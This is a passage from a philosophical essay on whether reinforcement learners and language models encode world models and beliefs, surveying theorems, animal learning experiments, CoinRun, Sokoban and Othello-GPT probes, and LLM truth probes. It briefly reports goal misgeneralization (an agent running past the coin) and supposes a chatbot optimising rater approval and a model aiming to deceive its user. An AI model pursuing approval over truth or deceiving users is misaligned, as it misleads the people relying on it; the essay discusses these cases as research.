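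The bound is less informative for rare events. If the door jams once in 100 presses, P is 0.01 and the bound for a perfect robot at n = 101 is 0.014, which is larger than P. The bound would therefore allow such a robot to act as though the door never jammed.

The theorem also requires the agent to handle many goals. The proof uses only either-or goals like the one above, but it needs about n of them for each combination of situation, action and next situation. In an environment with 20 situations and 5 actions, that comes to 100,000 goals at a depth of 50. A robot that knows one delivery route very well falls far short of this condition.

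However, Richens and colleagues also proved that a myopic agent, which pursues only goals it must achieve at the very next step, can be perfect at every such goal without encoding a world model. A robot that has to get the door open immediately needs to know only that pressing the button is its best chance. It would press the button whether that worked 60% or 90% of the time, so its choices place no useful limit on the probability.

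Agents in one experiment learned from records of random movement through an artificial environment with 20 situations and 5 actions. Agents with longer records could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and their error fell roughly in proportion to the inverse square root of the goal depth, as the formula would suggest. The theorem's conditions may therefore be stricter than necessary, at least in very small worlds.

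Richens and colleagues caution that they have shown only that the policy contains a world model. The agent may not use it to plan, and they make no further claim about what the agent knows.

### Bets and memory

This theorem's guarantee disappears if an agent fails completely at a single relevant goal, and it applies only to agents that can see everything relevant. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes both conditions. Its theorems use average regret, where regret is how far a policy's success falls short of the best achievable, and they cover agents that sometimes choose at random.

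Nayebi reduces prediction to having the agent bet on whether a certain observation will follow a certain course of action. If the observation has a 90% chance, the right bet wins 90% of the time and the wrong one 10%, so a wrong bet gives a regret of 1 − 0.1/0.9, or about 0.89. An agent with an average regret of 0.09 on bets like this can bet wrongly only about a tenth of the time. If the chance is 55%, a wrong bet gives a regret of only about 0.18, so an agent with the same average could be wrong about half the time. An agent with low regret must therefore get the clear cases right, but may often be wrong on close ones.

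The same reasoning shows when an agent needs memory. Suppose the policy robot faces a shut door on two runs, and the camera image is the same on both. On one run it has passed a notice that the door is locked, and the button has a 10% chance of working. On the other there was no notice, and the chance is 90%. If the robot's memory is in the same state on both runs, it has to bet the same way, and its average regret is at least 0.44. If a robot has a lower average regret, its memory state must therefore differ between the two runs. Nayebi calls such memory "belief-like" because it holds information about things the agent cannot currently observe.

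Bets of this kind reveal only which outcome is more likely. The best bet can be the same every time in two environments, even though the event has a 60% chance in one and a 90% chance in the other. To estimate the probability an agent is acting on, an investigator can offer it a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. The agent's probability is close to the chance of winning at which it starts to prefer the lottery. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, Nayebi's bound on the average squared error is 0.0025, which corresponds to an error of about 0.05.

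These results depend on a varied set of tests. If the right bet were always "yes", an agent that always said "yes" would have no regret and would need no information. This is the same flaw as in the good regulator theorem. Nayebi adds that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, reach a similar conclusion about memory and tested it in a small maze called ForkWorld. A corridor leads to a fork with one arm up and one down. The agent knows which end it has to reach, but in half of the conditions the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, and it has to discover this for itself. An agent without memory reached the right end only 19% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from choosing an arm at random, because it was often still at the fork when time ran out. An agent that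 could see its last few moves succeeded 88% of the time, and agents with a more general kind of memory succeeded 75% to 78% of the time.

They then trained a probe (a small classifier that reads a property from a network's internal activity) to tell whether the controls were swapped. When agents first arrived at the fork, the probe was right 48% of the time, no better than guessing, because nothing had yet revealed the answer. After the agents had tried an arm and come back, it was right 97% to 100% of the time for those with memory and 50% for the one without. Training had already ended, and the controls could differ between runs, so the agents with memory must have picked up this fact during the run. In the terms used earlier, their memory was truth-responsive on this point.

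Under Yamin and colleagues' theorem, an agent's memory must distinguish two versions of an environment only if they call for different actions. Recovering what each action does requires the further assumption that the memory contains enough information to estimate values for an additional set of goals. In ForkWorld, a higher success rate did not always come with more recoverable information. The memory of the agent that succeeded 88% of the time cut errors in predicting its next position at the fork from 47% to 33%, while the memory of an agent that succeeded 75% of the time cut them from 46% to 17%.

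### World models inside value estimates

A Q-learning estimate can be accurate only about reward, but *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) shows that estimates for several goals can together determine how the environment works. Similarly, a person's distances from several towns can fix their position on a map, although each distance involves only one town.

Value estimates for a single goal may not be enough to work out where each move leads. In a maze where the only reward is for reaching the exit, the value of a square depends only on its distance from the exit. Two squares that are equally far away have the same value, so one cannot tell from the estimates which of them a move leads to.

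Suppose a temperamental lift takes the office robot to either the hall or the lobby. Both are equally far from the mail room, so its estimates for mail deliveries reveal nothing about the lift. For kitchen deliveries, arriving in the hall is worth 10 and arriving in the lobby is worth 4. If the robot's estimate for taking the lift to get to the kitchen is 8.2, and p is the probability of the hall, then

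10p + 4(1 − p) = 8.2

and p is 0.7. Letcher and colleagues' method, P-learning, does this on a large scale. It keeps the value estimates fixed and adjusts a candidate world model until it fits them.

The number of goals needed depends on how unpredictable the environment is. If every action has only one possible result, one goal is almost always enough, because most ways of assigning rewards give every situation a different value. The maze is an exception because its all-or-nothing reward produces ties. If an action can lead to any of N known situations, N − 1 suitable goals are enough. If any situation can follow any other, there must be as many goals as situations. Training an agent on a single goal with many policies or discounts does not generally make up for having too few goals.

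In one set of experiments, agents trained to reach four fingertip positions with a simulated two-jointed arm. Their value estimates were rough, with a normalised error of 0.57, but the error of the extracted world model was only 0.00012. Letcher and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside that model. These policies did almost as well as possible on goals the original agents had never trained for, including making the joints turn at a given speed. Across networks of different sizes, agents that earned more reward had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error.

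Letcher and colleagues also trained two agents to drive a simulated car up a hill, one with goals about position and one with goals about speed. The two agents' world models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the truth. Both models were fairly accurate, but the result illustrates that two systems can agree because they share an error. The method requires the investigator to know the rewards, and Letcher and colleagues have not extended it to agents with hidden information or tested it in very large environments.

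### When an accurate percept doesn't pay

The fitness-beats-truth theorem seems to contradict all this. Its background is the interface theory of perception, developed by the psychologist Donald Hoffman and others. On this theory, the senses are like icons on a computer desktop, which help people use the machine while hiding what goes on inside it.

*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) explains the idea with a frog whose eggs need moderately salty water. In the example, salinity runs from 1 to 11, and the payoffs for laying eggs at each level are 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0. The frog's senses can produce only two percepts.

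| What the two percepts distinguish | Average payoff for each |
|---|---|
| Levels 1–6 from levels 7–11 | 11 and 9.2 |
| Levels 4–8 from all others | 17.6 and 4 |

With the first pair, the frog can tell whether the water's salinity is in the lower or upper half of the range. This is accurate but nearly useless, because the eggs do about equally well in either half. With the second pair, the frog can tell whether the salinity is middling or extreme, which is what matters for the eggs. Interface theorists do not count the second pair as veridical, because fresh water and very salty water produce the same percept.

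The theorem in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, 2017 draft) compares two strategies for choosing when perception is ambiguous. The "Truth" strategy finds the most probable state of the world behind each percept and chooses as if that state were certain. The "Fitness-only" strategy averages the payoffs of all the possible states, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a grey pool has a 40% chance of being in a state worth 10 points and a 30% chance of being in each of two states worth nothing. A green pool is worth 6 points whatever its state. The Truth strategy picks the grey pool, because its most probable state is worth 10 points, and gets 4 points on average. The Fitness-only strategy picks the green pool and gets 6.

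According to the paper's 2020 published version, the Fitness-only strategy does consistently better, and its advantage grows with the number of possible percepts. The paper concludes that natural selection does not favour accurate perception. A companion paper, *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (2020), examines whether payoffs preserve the structure of the world, such as the order of amounts from small to large. According to Dalla Riva's *Between Interface and Truth*, it found that the payoffs for a single task almost never do so when there are many possible states. The companion paper notes that it covers only four kinds of structure.

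The obvious objection is that the winning percept is accurate too. A frog that perceives "good" at levels 4 to 8 is right about the payoff. It is also right about the water, since those levels are in the middle and much saltier water would have produced the other percept. The percept omits the order of the levels but doesn't misrepresent it.

The contest between the two strategies has a similar weakness. The Fitness-only strategy needs accurate probabilities for the states of the world to average the payoffs correctly. The Truth strategy starts with the same probabilities but then treats the most likely state as certain. It loses because it discards information about uncertainty that anyone who cared about truth would want to keep.

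Another objection is that animals can often do something about a bad situation. Dalla Riva describes an argument that an animal with the wrong amount of salt in its body has to know whether it needs more or less. If it perceived only "extreme", it would know that something was wrong but not how to correct it.

### Adding more goals

Berke and colleagues extend the frog example by supposing that the frog also eats fly larvae, which are most nutritious in fresh water. A frog that can only tell middling from extreme salinity cannot find them, because fresh and very salty water seem the same to it. A separate percept tuned to larvae would not help with the eggs. The more such tasks the frog has, the more it needs to know how salty the water actually is.

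Berke and colleagues tested this in simulations with 11 amounts of a resource and two percepts, red and green. Each population had 1,000 agents, which started with random rules for which amounts looked red and which looked green. In each generation, an agent made 100 choices and left offspring in proportion to its total payoff, with occasional mutations. Agents always knew which task they faced and could adjust their actions to it, but their percepts stayed the same across tasks. A rule counted as veridical if each colour covered an unbroken range of amounts. After 1,500 generations, a veridical rule was the most common one in 8% of runs with a single task, 12% with five tasks and 97% with 2,000. It took 200 tasks for a veridical rule to be the most common in a majority of runs.

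With 2,000 tasks, 82% of the surviving agents had a rule that divided the amounts into a lower and an upper half. The same percept was nearly useless to the egg-laying frog. It was common here because different tasks gave the highest reward at different amounts, and knowing whether an amount was low or high often helped a little.

The result depends on the percepts staying fixed when the goal changes. If the frog's senses could change with its goal, it could have one misleading percept for laying eggs and another for finding larvae. Berke and colleagues argue that human vision does not work this way, because two equal lines in a visual illusion still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. They acknowledge that psychologists dispute whether this is true in general. A trained policy's percepts may not stay fixed, because a network that receives the goal along with the camera image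 can process the image differently for each goal.

Dalla Riva proves a general version. If tasks that treat two states differently come up often enough to matter, and there are enough percepts, the best fixed set of percepts distinguishes those states. If no such task comes up, merging the two states does not hurt performance. With too few percepts, the best set keeps the distinctions that matter most. Dalla Riva calls this "ecological veridicality" and treats fitness-beats-truth as the case with only one task.

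The two lines of research therefore overlap. The value estimates in the maze fail to separate two squares equally far from the exit, and the frog's percept fails to separate fresh water from brine, because in each case the single task rewards both equally. Further goals can make the difference matter. Dalla Riva's condition is also very close to Nayebi's remark that goals cannot force an agent to make distinctions they never test. But Berke and colleagues' simulations concern a percept that all tasks share, whereas Richens and colleagues' theorem is about the policy as a whole and does not require any part of it to stay the same across goals.

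### Encoded information and a truth norm

These theorems weaken one argument against crediting trained systems with beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues argued that a false internal state could serve a text predictor as well as a true one. But if an agent has many long-term goals, large errors in its internal state would make it fail at some of them. A robot that acted as though a door opened half as often as it really did would choose badly on some of the either-or goals, and training for success would tend to correct the error, even if nobody rewarded accuracy.

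However, the correction applies only to predictions. The navigators' picture of a motionless Earth predicts where the stars will appear, so a policy built on it could meet every condition in Richens and colleagues' theorem, which requires only that the picture give accurate probabilities for what happens next.

The result also doesn't identify a particular state that holds the information. The investigator learns the door's probability by comparing the robot's choices across many goals, and the robot may never work out that number itself. A giant lookup table that made the same choices would contain the same world model in this sense. To apply a truth norm to the robot, we would have to find a state inside it that can be wrong and show that this state affects what the robot does.

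The encoded model has to be accurate because the theorem assumes that the agent succeeds. Richens and colleagues contrast their result with older theorems, such as Leonard Savage's, that fit beliefs and desires to an agent's choices. It may be possible to fit beliefs even to an agent that acts at random, so the fit shows nothing about what the agent has learned. They also describe a variant in which the agent need not succeed but must act consistently with its own world model. The same procedure then recovers that model, whether it is true or false.

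A robot in this variant might consistently act as though the door opened 70% of the time when it opened only 20%. The mathematics measures the gap between the two figures and, given a set of goals, how many deliveries fail because of it. Under a truth norm, the robot's figure would be defective even if no delivery ever depended on that door. The theorems neither imply nor rule out that the robot is subject to such a norm.

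What a successful policy must encode also depends on what counts as success. Language models do not meet the conditions of Richens and colleagues' theorem, since they see only part of a changing world, but the same reasoning suggests that a chatbot whose only goal was approval would need accurate information about what its raters will approve. It would not need to recognize a bug that they always miss. A coding agent that also had to keep the programs running for customers would need to tell which ones had the bug, because those would crash even if the raters had approved them.

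## Experiments on animals and game-playing networks trained by reward

The theorems let us infer what a policy encodes from its success at many goals. Experimenters can instead change one thing and see whether a trained animal or network acts differently. Psychologists worked out how to do this with rats, which learn to press levers for food much as the policy robot learns to turn left for points. A rat might press because it expects food and wants it, or because past food strengthened a link between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing. According to *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning* (Blaisdell, 2017), Edward Thorndike's law of effect explained all such learning in the second way, with food strengthening the link but not being part of what the animal learns.

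### The outcome devaluation test

In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson found a way to tell the two explanations apart. *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) describes the design. Hungry rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of pellet, sugar or grain, and received the other kind free. The experimenters then removed the lever and made each rat ill after it ate one of the two kinds, until it refused to eat that kind. When they returned the lever, pressing it no longer produced food. Rats that had learned to refuse the pellets they used to work for pressed less than rats that had learned to refuse the free ones.

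The rats must have combined two things they had learned at different times, that pressing the lever brought this pellet and that this pellet was now bad. They had not fallen ill while pressing, which might have taught them to avoid the lever itself, and no pellets arrived during the test, so the nasty taste could not have discouraged pressing directly. Blaisdell finds a 1985 experiment by Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla even more compelling. Their rats pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another. After the experimenters made one food aversive, the rats cut back on the action that had earned it and kept doing the other.

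The rats in the 1981 experiments had little practice. They earned 50 rewards for single presses and then 50 more at an average of one for every nine presses, according to Nelson's *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (2006). In 1982 Adams compared rats that had earned 100 rewards with rats that had earned 500. An aversion to the food reduced pressing after 100 rewards, but after 500, rats with the aversion pressed about as often as rats without it. When pellets started arriving again, the rats that had earned 500 rewards and had the aversion did press less, so they had learned to dislike the food even though the dislike had not affected their pressing until then.

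Psychologists call this kind of pressing a habit. The two kinds of control can also operate together. Even the lightly trained rats kept pressing a little, and in a passage reproduced in the lecture slides *minor action puzzle*, Dickinson later speculated that this remaining pressing was habitual.

Repetition alone does not explain habits. In another of Adams's experiments, rats that earned only about 100 rewards but received many more for free also kept pressing after the food became aversive. Bouton (2021) reports in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* that rats which could earn food only while a tone sounded were still sensitive to its value after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, whereas other procedures produce habits after about 360. Bouton and his colleagues found that habits formed when every tone brought food but not when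 only half the tones did. He suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable.

The effect of overtraining has also been hard to reproduce in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failed attempts. *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) suggests that participants in one widely used test appeared to act out of habit only because the test had not made the reward unattractive enough. Participants who still want the reward have a good reason to keep responding, so their responding is not evidence of habit.

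### The belief criterion

Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson argued in 1990 that we should explain an animal's action by its mental states only if experiments show that the action comes from a belief about what the action will cause and a desire for that result. *GOALIATH*, a more recent theory of goal-directed behaviour, calls these requirements the belief criterion and the desire criterion.

Devaluation mainly tests for the desire, because it changes the value of the food but not what the lever does. To test the belief, experimenters have to change what the lever does. Nelson describes a 1998 experiment in which rats pressed two levers for pellets. The experimenters then began delivering sugar solution at random times, and pressing one of the levers delayed it. Rats that had earned 120 rewards on each lever learned to press the delaying lever less than the other, but rats that had earned 360 on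 each kept pressing both.

This second kind of test is more relevant to truth. Devaluation can show that a rat presses a lever because it expects food, whether or not that expectation is true. Changing what the lever does shows whether the rat adjusts its behaviour to the change. People did better than the overtrained rats on a similar test. In the three experiments reported in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025), participants practised for three days on a key that made a reward more likely. When pressing began to make the reward less likely, they cut back as much as people who had practised less.

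Behaviour can look purposeful and still fail the belief criterion. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe a pigeon that pecked at a small visual signal because food had always followed the signal. The experimenters then made pecking cancel the food. The pecking gradually died out, so the food came back, and the bird started pecking again. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If the pigeon had believed that pecking produced food, getting meals without pecking should have weakened the belief, but those meals revived the pecking.

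An animal can also fail a test for other reasons. Heyes and Dickinson mention that switching rats from hunger to thirst changed how they worked for sugar solution only if the rats had previously drunk it while thirsty. The other rats may have known how to get the solution but not that it would relieve thirst.

Rats can also learn things that have earned them no food. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats explore a maze with 15 junctions and no food in it for ten days. On the eleventh day the rats found food at the end, and the next day they took as few wrong turns as rats that had always found food there. A REINFORCE learner could not have done this, because its update is zero when the total reward is zero. The comparison is imperfect because leaving the maze may itself have been a small reward.

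### Whether a habit can be false

When an overtrained rat presses a lever for food it would refuse, its behavior is out of date, but it is hard to say what the rat has got wrong. If it has only a link from the lever to a movement, that link contains no claim about food. A standing order that keeps paying for a gym its owner has stopped visiting is also out of date, but it isn't false in the way a diary entry about the gym's opening hours could be.

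This intuition is less convincing when the world has changed rather than the value of the reward. Blaisdell mentions a 1908 experiment by Harvey Carr and John Watson, in which well-trained rats ran into the end wall of a maze after the experimenters had shortened an alley. We would naturally say that the rats took the alley to be longer than it was. Their habit had worked because the length of their run matched that of the alley. On a teleosemantic theory, a brain state that persisted because of this match would have the function of matching the alley, and would now misrepresent it. A habit could therefore involve an inaccurate state even if the rat failed the belief criterion.

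A rat's habit of pressing a lever for food might also depend on a stored estimate of reward, like the one in Q-learning. Once the food makes the rat ill, a high estimate for pressing is false, though only about reward. Another rat with just a direct link between the lever and the movement could press at the same rate without containing anything false. We therefore can't tell from the pressing alone whether a habit involves an error.

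Looking for information before acting seems a better sign of belief. Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2016), in *Active inference and learning*, imagine an owl hunting a mouse whose position is uncertain. The owl does best to fly first to a place from which it can see the mouse. An owl whose policy does not depend on beliefs would fly straight at the mouse, which works only if the mouse's position is obvious. But Friston and colleagues show, in a mathematical model, that an animal can form a habit of looking first by learning from its own earlier goal-directed behaviour. An owl that looks first may therefore be acting on a belief about what it doesn't know, or only repeating a habit.

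### The agent that ran past the coin

Experimenters cannot devalue a frozen network's reward in the same way, but they can move the object that earned it during training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using a video game called CoinRun. The player runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters, and the only reward is for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

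The agent still got past obstacles in levels it had never seen, so its movements were truth-responsive about the obstacles but not about the coin. Its behaviour was signal-responsive, in that it did what the signal used to reward. That can be quite different from getting reward now, and in this case reaching the end of the level without the coin earned nothing.

One could say that the agent wanted the coin and falsely believed it was at the end, or that it wanted to reach the end and made no mistake. The first description is awkward because the coin was visible on the screen, but an interpretationist would want to see more behaviour before choosing. Langosco, Koch and colleagues found that the failure became less common when they placed the coin at random in as few as 2% of the training levels. This explains how the agent came to run past the coin, but does not show whether anything inside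 it represented the coin's location.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside an agent that played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The agent had learned by a model-free method over 250 million moves. Its network had three layers, each of which stored 32 numbers for every square of the board and updated them three times before each move.

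The researchers guessed that a planning agent would keep track of two things about each square: the direction from which it would next step onto the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either could be "never". After the agent finished its games, they labelled each square with what had happened and trained linear probes to predict the labels from the network's activity. Each probe was given only the 32 numbers for one square in one layer. On new games, these probes did far better than probes given the board itself, so the network must have already done most of the computation needed for the predictions.

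Across the whole board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The agent seemed to build several routes at a time, extending some forward from a box and others backward from a target. In some examples it started with an obvious route and replaced it with a longer one when the first was blocked. Bush and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent evaluates its plans, though the evidence here is a set of examples rather than a measurement. They also made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 games. During the wait, the plans that the probes read became better predictions of what the agent did later.

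To find out whether the agent used these plans, the researchers designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the pattern that the probe had learned for "never" to the network's activity for squares on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the pattern for the appropriate direction. They counted a test as a success only if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. In 200 levels the routes were for the agent itself, and in another 200 they were for a box. The researchers compared the results with those from random patterns of similar size.

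| Layer altered | Agent's path: probe pattern | Agent's path: random pattern | Box's path: probe pattern | Box's path: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns gave very uneven results. In the first layer, their success rate for the agent's path had a standard deviation of 32.7 percentage points, so some random patterns must have diverted the agent quite often. The evidence about boxes is clearest in the third layer and weakest in the first. The researchers also examined the network after every million moves for the first 50 million of training. The plans became easier to read around the time the agent began to solve more puzzles when given extra time to think.

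So an agent can learn to plan even if its training method doesn't require a model. Bush and colleagues found similar evidence in a simplified version of Pac-Man and in a network with a different design, but they leave open whether a typical agent in a typical environment would learn to plan.

It is less clear that the plans are beliefs. When the researchers wrote "this box will go right" into the network, the agent usually pushed the box right and so made it true. In that respect the plan is like the shopping list in Anscombe's story, which guides what the shopper puts in the basket. But the plans also depended on the facts. In some examples, the agent changed its plan when the researchers made walls appear or disappear during a game. Some states in the network must therefore carry information about the walls, and those would be better candidates for being true or false.

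### Reading a state and altering it

Suppose a probe can tell from the policy robot's activity whether the left door is open. The information is present in the robot, but it may not affect the turn. The robot might use it only to adjust its headlights, or not at all. To find out, an engineer could leave the door shut and set the activity to the pattern for "open". If the robot drives into the door, that activity helps control the turn.

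Altering a state shows what effects it has, and List requires beliefs and goals to make this kind of difference. A probe shows only what someone could learn from the state. An experimenter still has to move the door in a separate test to find out whether the state normally depends on the door's location. Artificial changes can also put a network into a condition that never occurs naturally, which is one reason to compare them with random patterns.

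Othello-GPT gives a clearer example of a false internal state, although it learned by prediction instead of reward. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained the network to predict the next legal move in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without ever showing it a board. Nonlinear probes could still read what was on each square with an error rate of about 1.7%, while linear probes had error rates above 20%. When the researchers altered the internal record of a square, the network predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. Unlike the Sokoban agent, it could not make the altered record true by acting on it, because the moves already played had fixed the real board.

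The earlier linear probes had failed because they classified discs as black or white. In 2023 Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that linear probes did work when they classified discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move. A 2024 analysis, *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, suggested that the network works out the board from many small local rules. The resulting record of the board can still be wrong about a square.

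Altering an animal's brain can also reveal knowledge that doesn't show in its behaviour. Nelson reports that when experimenters inactivated part of the prefrontal cortex in overtrained rats, the rats became sensitive to the value of the food again. They had apparently kept their knowledge of what the lever produced, even though that knowledge had stopped influencing their pressing. Bouton concludes that forming a habit inhibits goal-directed control without erasing it, since a change of surroundings or unexpected food can restore it. So a system may still contain information that it doesn't act on.

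### Acting for reasons

Whether a machine acts for reasons depends partly on whether it plans or acts from habit. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that artificial reinforcement learners can satisfy plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency. He thinks that those that use a model of their environment to plan ahead can do something more, which we may reasonably call acting for reasons. R-Max, for instance, chooses an action because its model predicts that the action will lead to reward. If the prediction is false, the system has acted on a mistake, which we can't say of a habit that only links a lever to a movement.

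The Sokoban agent is harder to classify, because its training was model-free but it seems to consider future pushes before it moves. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it predicts the consequences of possible actions, by whatever method, and uses those predictions to guide what it does. Someone who thinks acting for reasons requires a separate model could still deny that this agent does so, but if search is what matters, it may well qualify.

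Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that an agent can have intentions without planning. They compare model-free agents to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1, the fast, intuitive side of human thought. A chess player may recognise a position and know at once what to do, and a trained policy similarly goes straight from a situation to an action. They cite a legal definition of intention that does not mention planning. Under this definition, someone intends a result if they want it, believe their action might bring it about and act because of that belief.

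The definition does mention belief, however, and the overtrained rats suggest that an animal can perform a rewarded action without acting on a belief about its result. A record of reward therefore does not establish that an agent meets the definition. The comparison with human habits is also weak because a network that learned by trial and error may never have decided anything. Ashton and Franklin draw on the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who holds that habitual actions can be intentional, but only if the person has had a relevant conscious intention at some point. Someone who drives to work out of habit, for example, once decided to take that job and that road.

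Ashton and Franklin themselves warn that psychologists dispute whether the mind has two such systems. They also describe a trained agent as looking up its next action without reflection. This may be true of many model-free agents, but it poorly describes one that plans better when it has to wait five steps before moving.

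## Experiments on truth-tracking states inside language models

The researchers who altered Othello-GPT's record of the board knew what every square should contain. A comparable record in a language model would have to cover any sentence, including new ones. No engineer designed such a record, but a model might internally mark sentences as true or false and use those marks in generating text.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains why researchers look for truth-tracking states inside the model instead of using methods that work on people. To find out which of two events a person thinks is more likely, we can let them choose between a dollar if the first happens and a dollar if the second does. A language model cannot collect the dollar, and nobody knows whether it would care about money if it could. But an experimenter can read every number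 in the network, change any of them, and run the same sentence again without the model remembering the last attempt.

### Training a truth probe

A truth probe usually starts from sentences that people have labelled, such as "Paris is the capital of France" (true) and "Penguins can fly" (false). The experimenter runs each sentence through the model and records the activity at one layer, often at the last token, as a list of numbers h. The probe receives these numbers but not the sentence. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

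P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−s), where s = w · h + b

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probabilities fit the labels. Suppose the activity consisted of only two numbers instead of thousands, and training produced w = (2, −1) and b = 0. A sentence with activity (1.5, 1) would have s = 2 and a probability of 0.88. The experimenter then tests the probe on new sentences, preferably about new topics. Otherwise the probe might succeed by detecting the topic instead of truth, for example if most of the training sentences about France happened to be true.

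Steering tests whether the model uses the information the probe detects. In this example, subtracting w from the activity gives (−0.5, 2), for which s = −3 and the probability is 0.05. The experimenter puts the altered numbers back into the model, lets it finish its computation and checks whether it now treats the sentence as false.

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues trained probes without labels. Roughly, they looked for a reading of a model's internal activity that gave a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to one, as a reading of truth should. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe on labelled statements in 2023 and reported high accuracy. The same year, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark computed the direction from the average activity for false statements to the average for true ones. They could make a model treat true statements as false, and false ones as true, by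 altering its activity along that direction.

### What negation did to the early probes

Azaria and Mitchell's sentences did not include negations. Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method, so they did little better than guessing. Training the probes on other negated sentences did not solve the problem.

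A probe could fail in this way if it had learned to detect whether the things in a sentence usually go together. Paris, capitals and France go together whether or not the sentence contains "not". The original test could not reveal this, because a sentence without negation is usually true when the things it mentions go together.

Burns and colleagues' method was also unreliable when Levinstein and Herrmann rephrased sentences with negations. They argue that the method's requirement, consistency under negation, is too weak because many properties other than truth meet it. For example, if most Westerners believe a statement, they generally disbelieve its negation. A probe that detected what most Westerners believe could therefore meet the requirement nearly as well as one that detected truth.

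Marks and Tegmark looked for truth directions that also worked for more complex sentences. They found that the direction could differ even between closely related groups, such as positive and negative statements about cities. One of their hypotheses was that a model represents truth separately for different kinds of statement and has no general truth feature.

### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

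- Accuracy: the state is mostly right about statements on which we would expect the model to be right.
- Coherence: the state obeys logic and probability well enough, works for combinations of sentences, and stays the same when someone rephrases a sentence without changing its meaning.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading the state works across subjects, such as cities, numbers and people.
- Use: the model relies on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, to work out what to output.

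To test whether a model uses such a state, an experimenter might ask it what to take on a walk in the rain, offering an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and then push the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood. If the model switches to recommending the newspaper, the state probably affected its advice. This is a more demanding test than changing a yes-or-no answer, because the model has to combine the supposed belief with a goal. But the result is harder to interpret than that of a grammar test, in which changing a noun from plural to singular should change "are" to "is", because the advice also depends on which goal the model has. A model with the goal of deceiving its user would also do better with true beliefs, but would give different advice.

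Herrmann and Levinstein include accuracy as a requirement, even though beliefs can be false, because a state that was usually wrong would not help to explain a model's success. They compare the researcher to someone learning an unknown language, who has to assume at first that the speakers are right about whether it is raining. Once a method works on settled facts, researchers can use it to look for systematic errors. Herrmann and Levinstein also considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones, but it is hard to know which falsehoods a model ought to believe after training on most of the good writing on the internet.

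Requiring a model to represent truth the same way across subjects is partly a matter of convenience for the researcher. A model might store truths about cities in one way and truths about numbers in another, and use both competently. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but not a single belief-like representation. They hoped that newer tools for extracting features from networks would make more uniform readings possible. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that using the resulting feature maps for tasks such as lie detection generally worked no better than simpler methods. A feature labelled "God" might also respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text.

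The directions that Mendozza and Søgaard reported in 2026 did fairly well on accuracy and use but were only moderately coherent. This does not rule out belief, since people are not fully coherent either, but it is harder to say what a model believes when two wordings of the same claim get different readings.

No score on these criteria settles whether a false state is at fault. Hofweber and colleagues think that depends on the purpose of the model's training.

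### Truth, popular opinion, speakers and approval

A probe has to be trained on sentences whose truth or falsity nobody disputes. Most people therefore believe the true ones, most speakers would assert them, and most raters would approve of them. A probe could succeed by detecting a state that tracks what people believe, say or approve of instead of what is true. To find out which of these the state tracks, experimenters need sentences on which they differ.

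| What the state tracks | A common superstition | A well-known fact, in text by someone who denies it | "This program works", when raters miss its bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | False | True | False, if the model has found the bug |
| What most people say | True | True | No common opinion to track |
| What this speaker would say | Depends on the speaker | False | Depends on the speaker |
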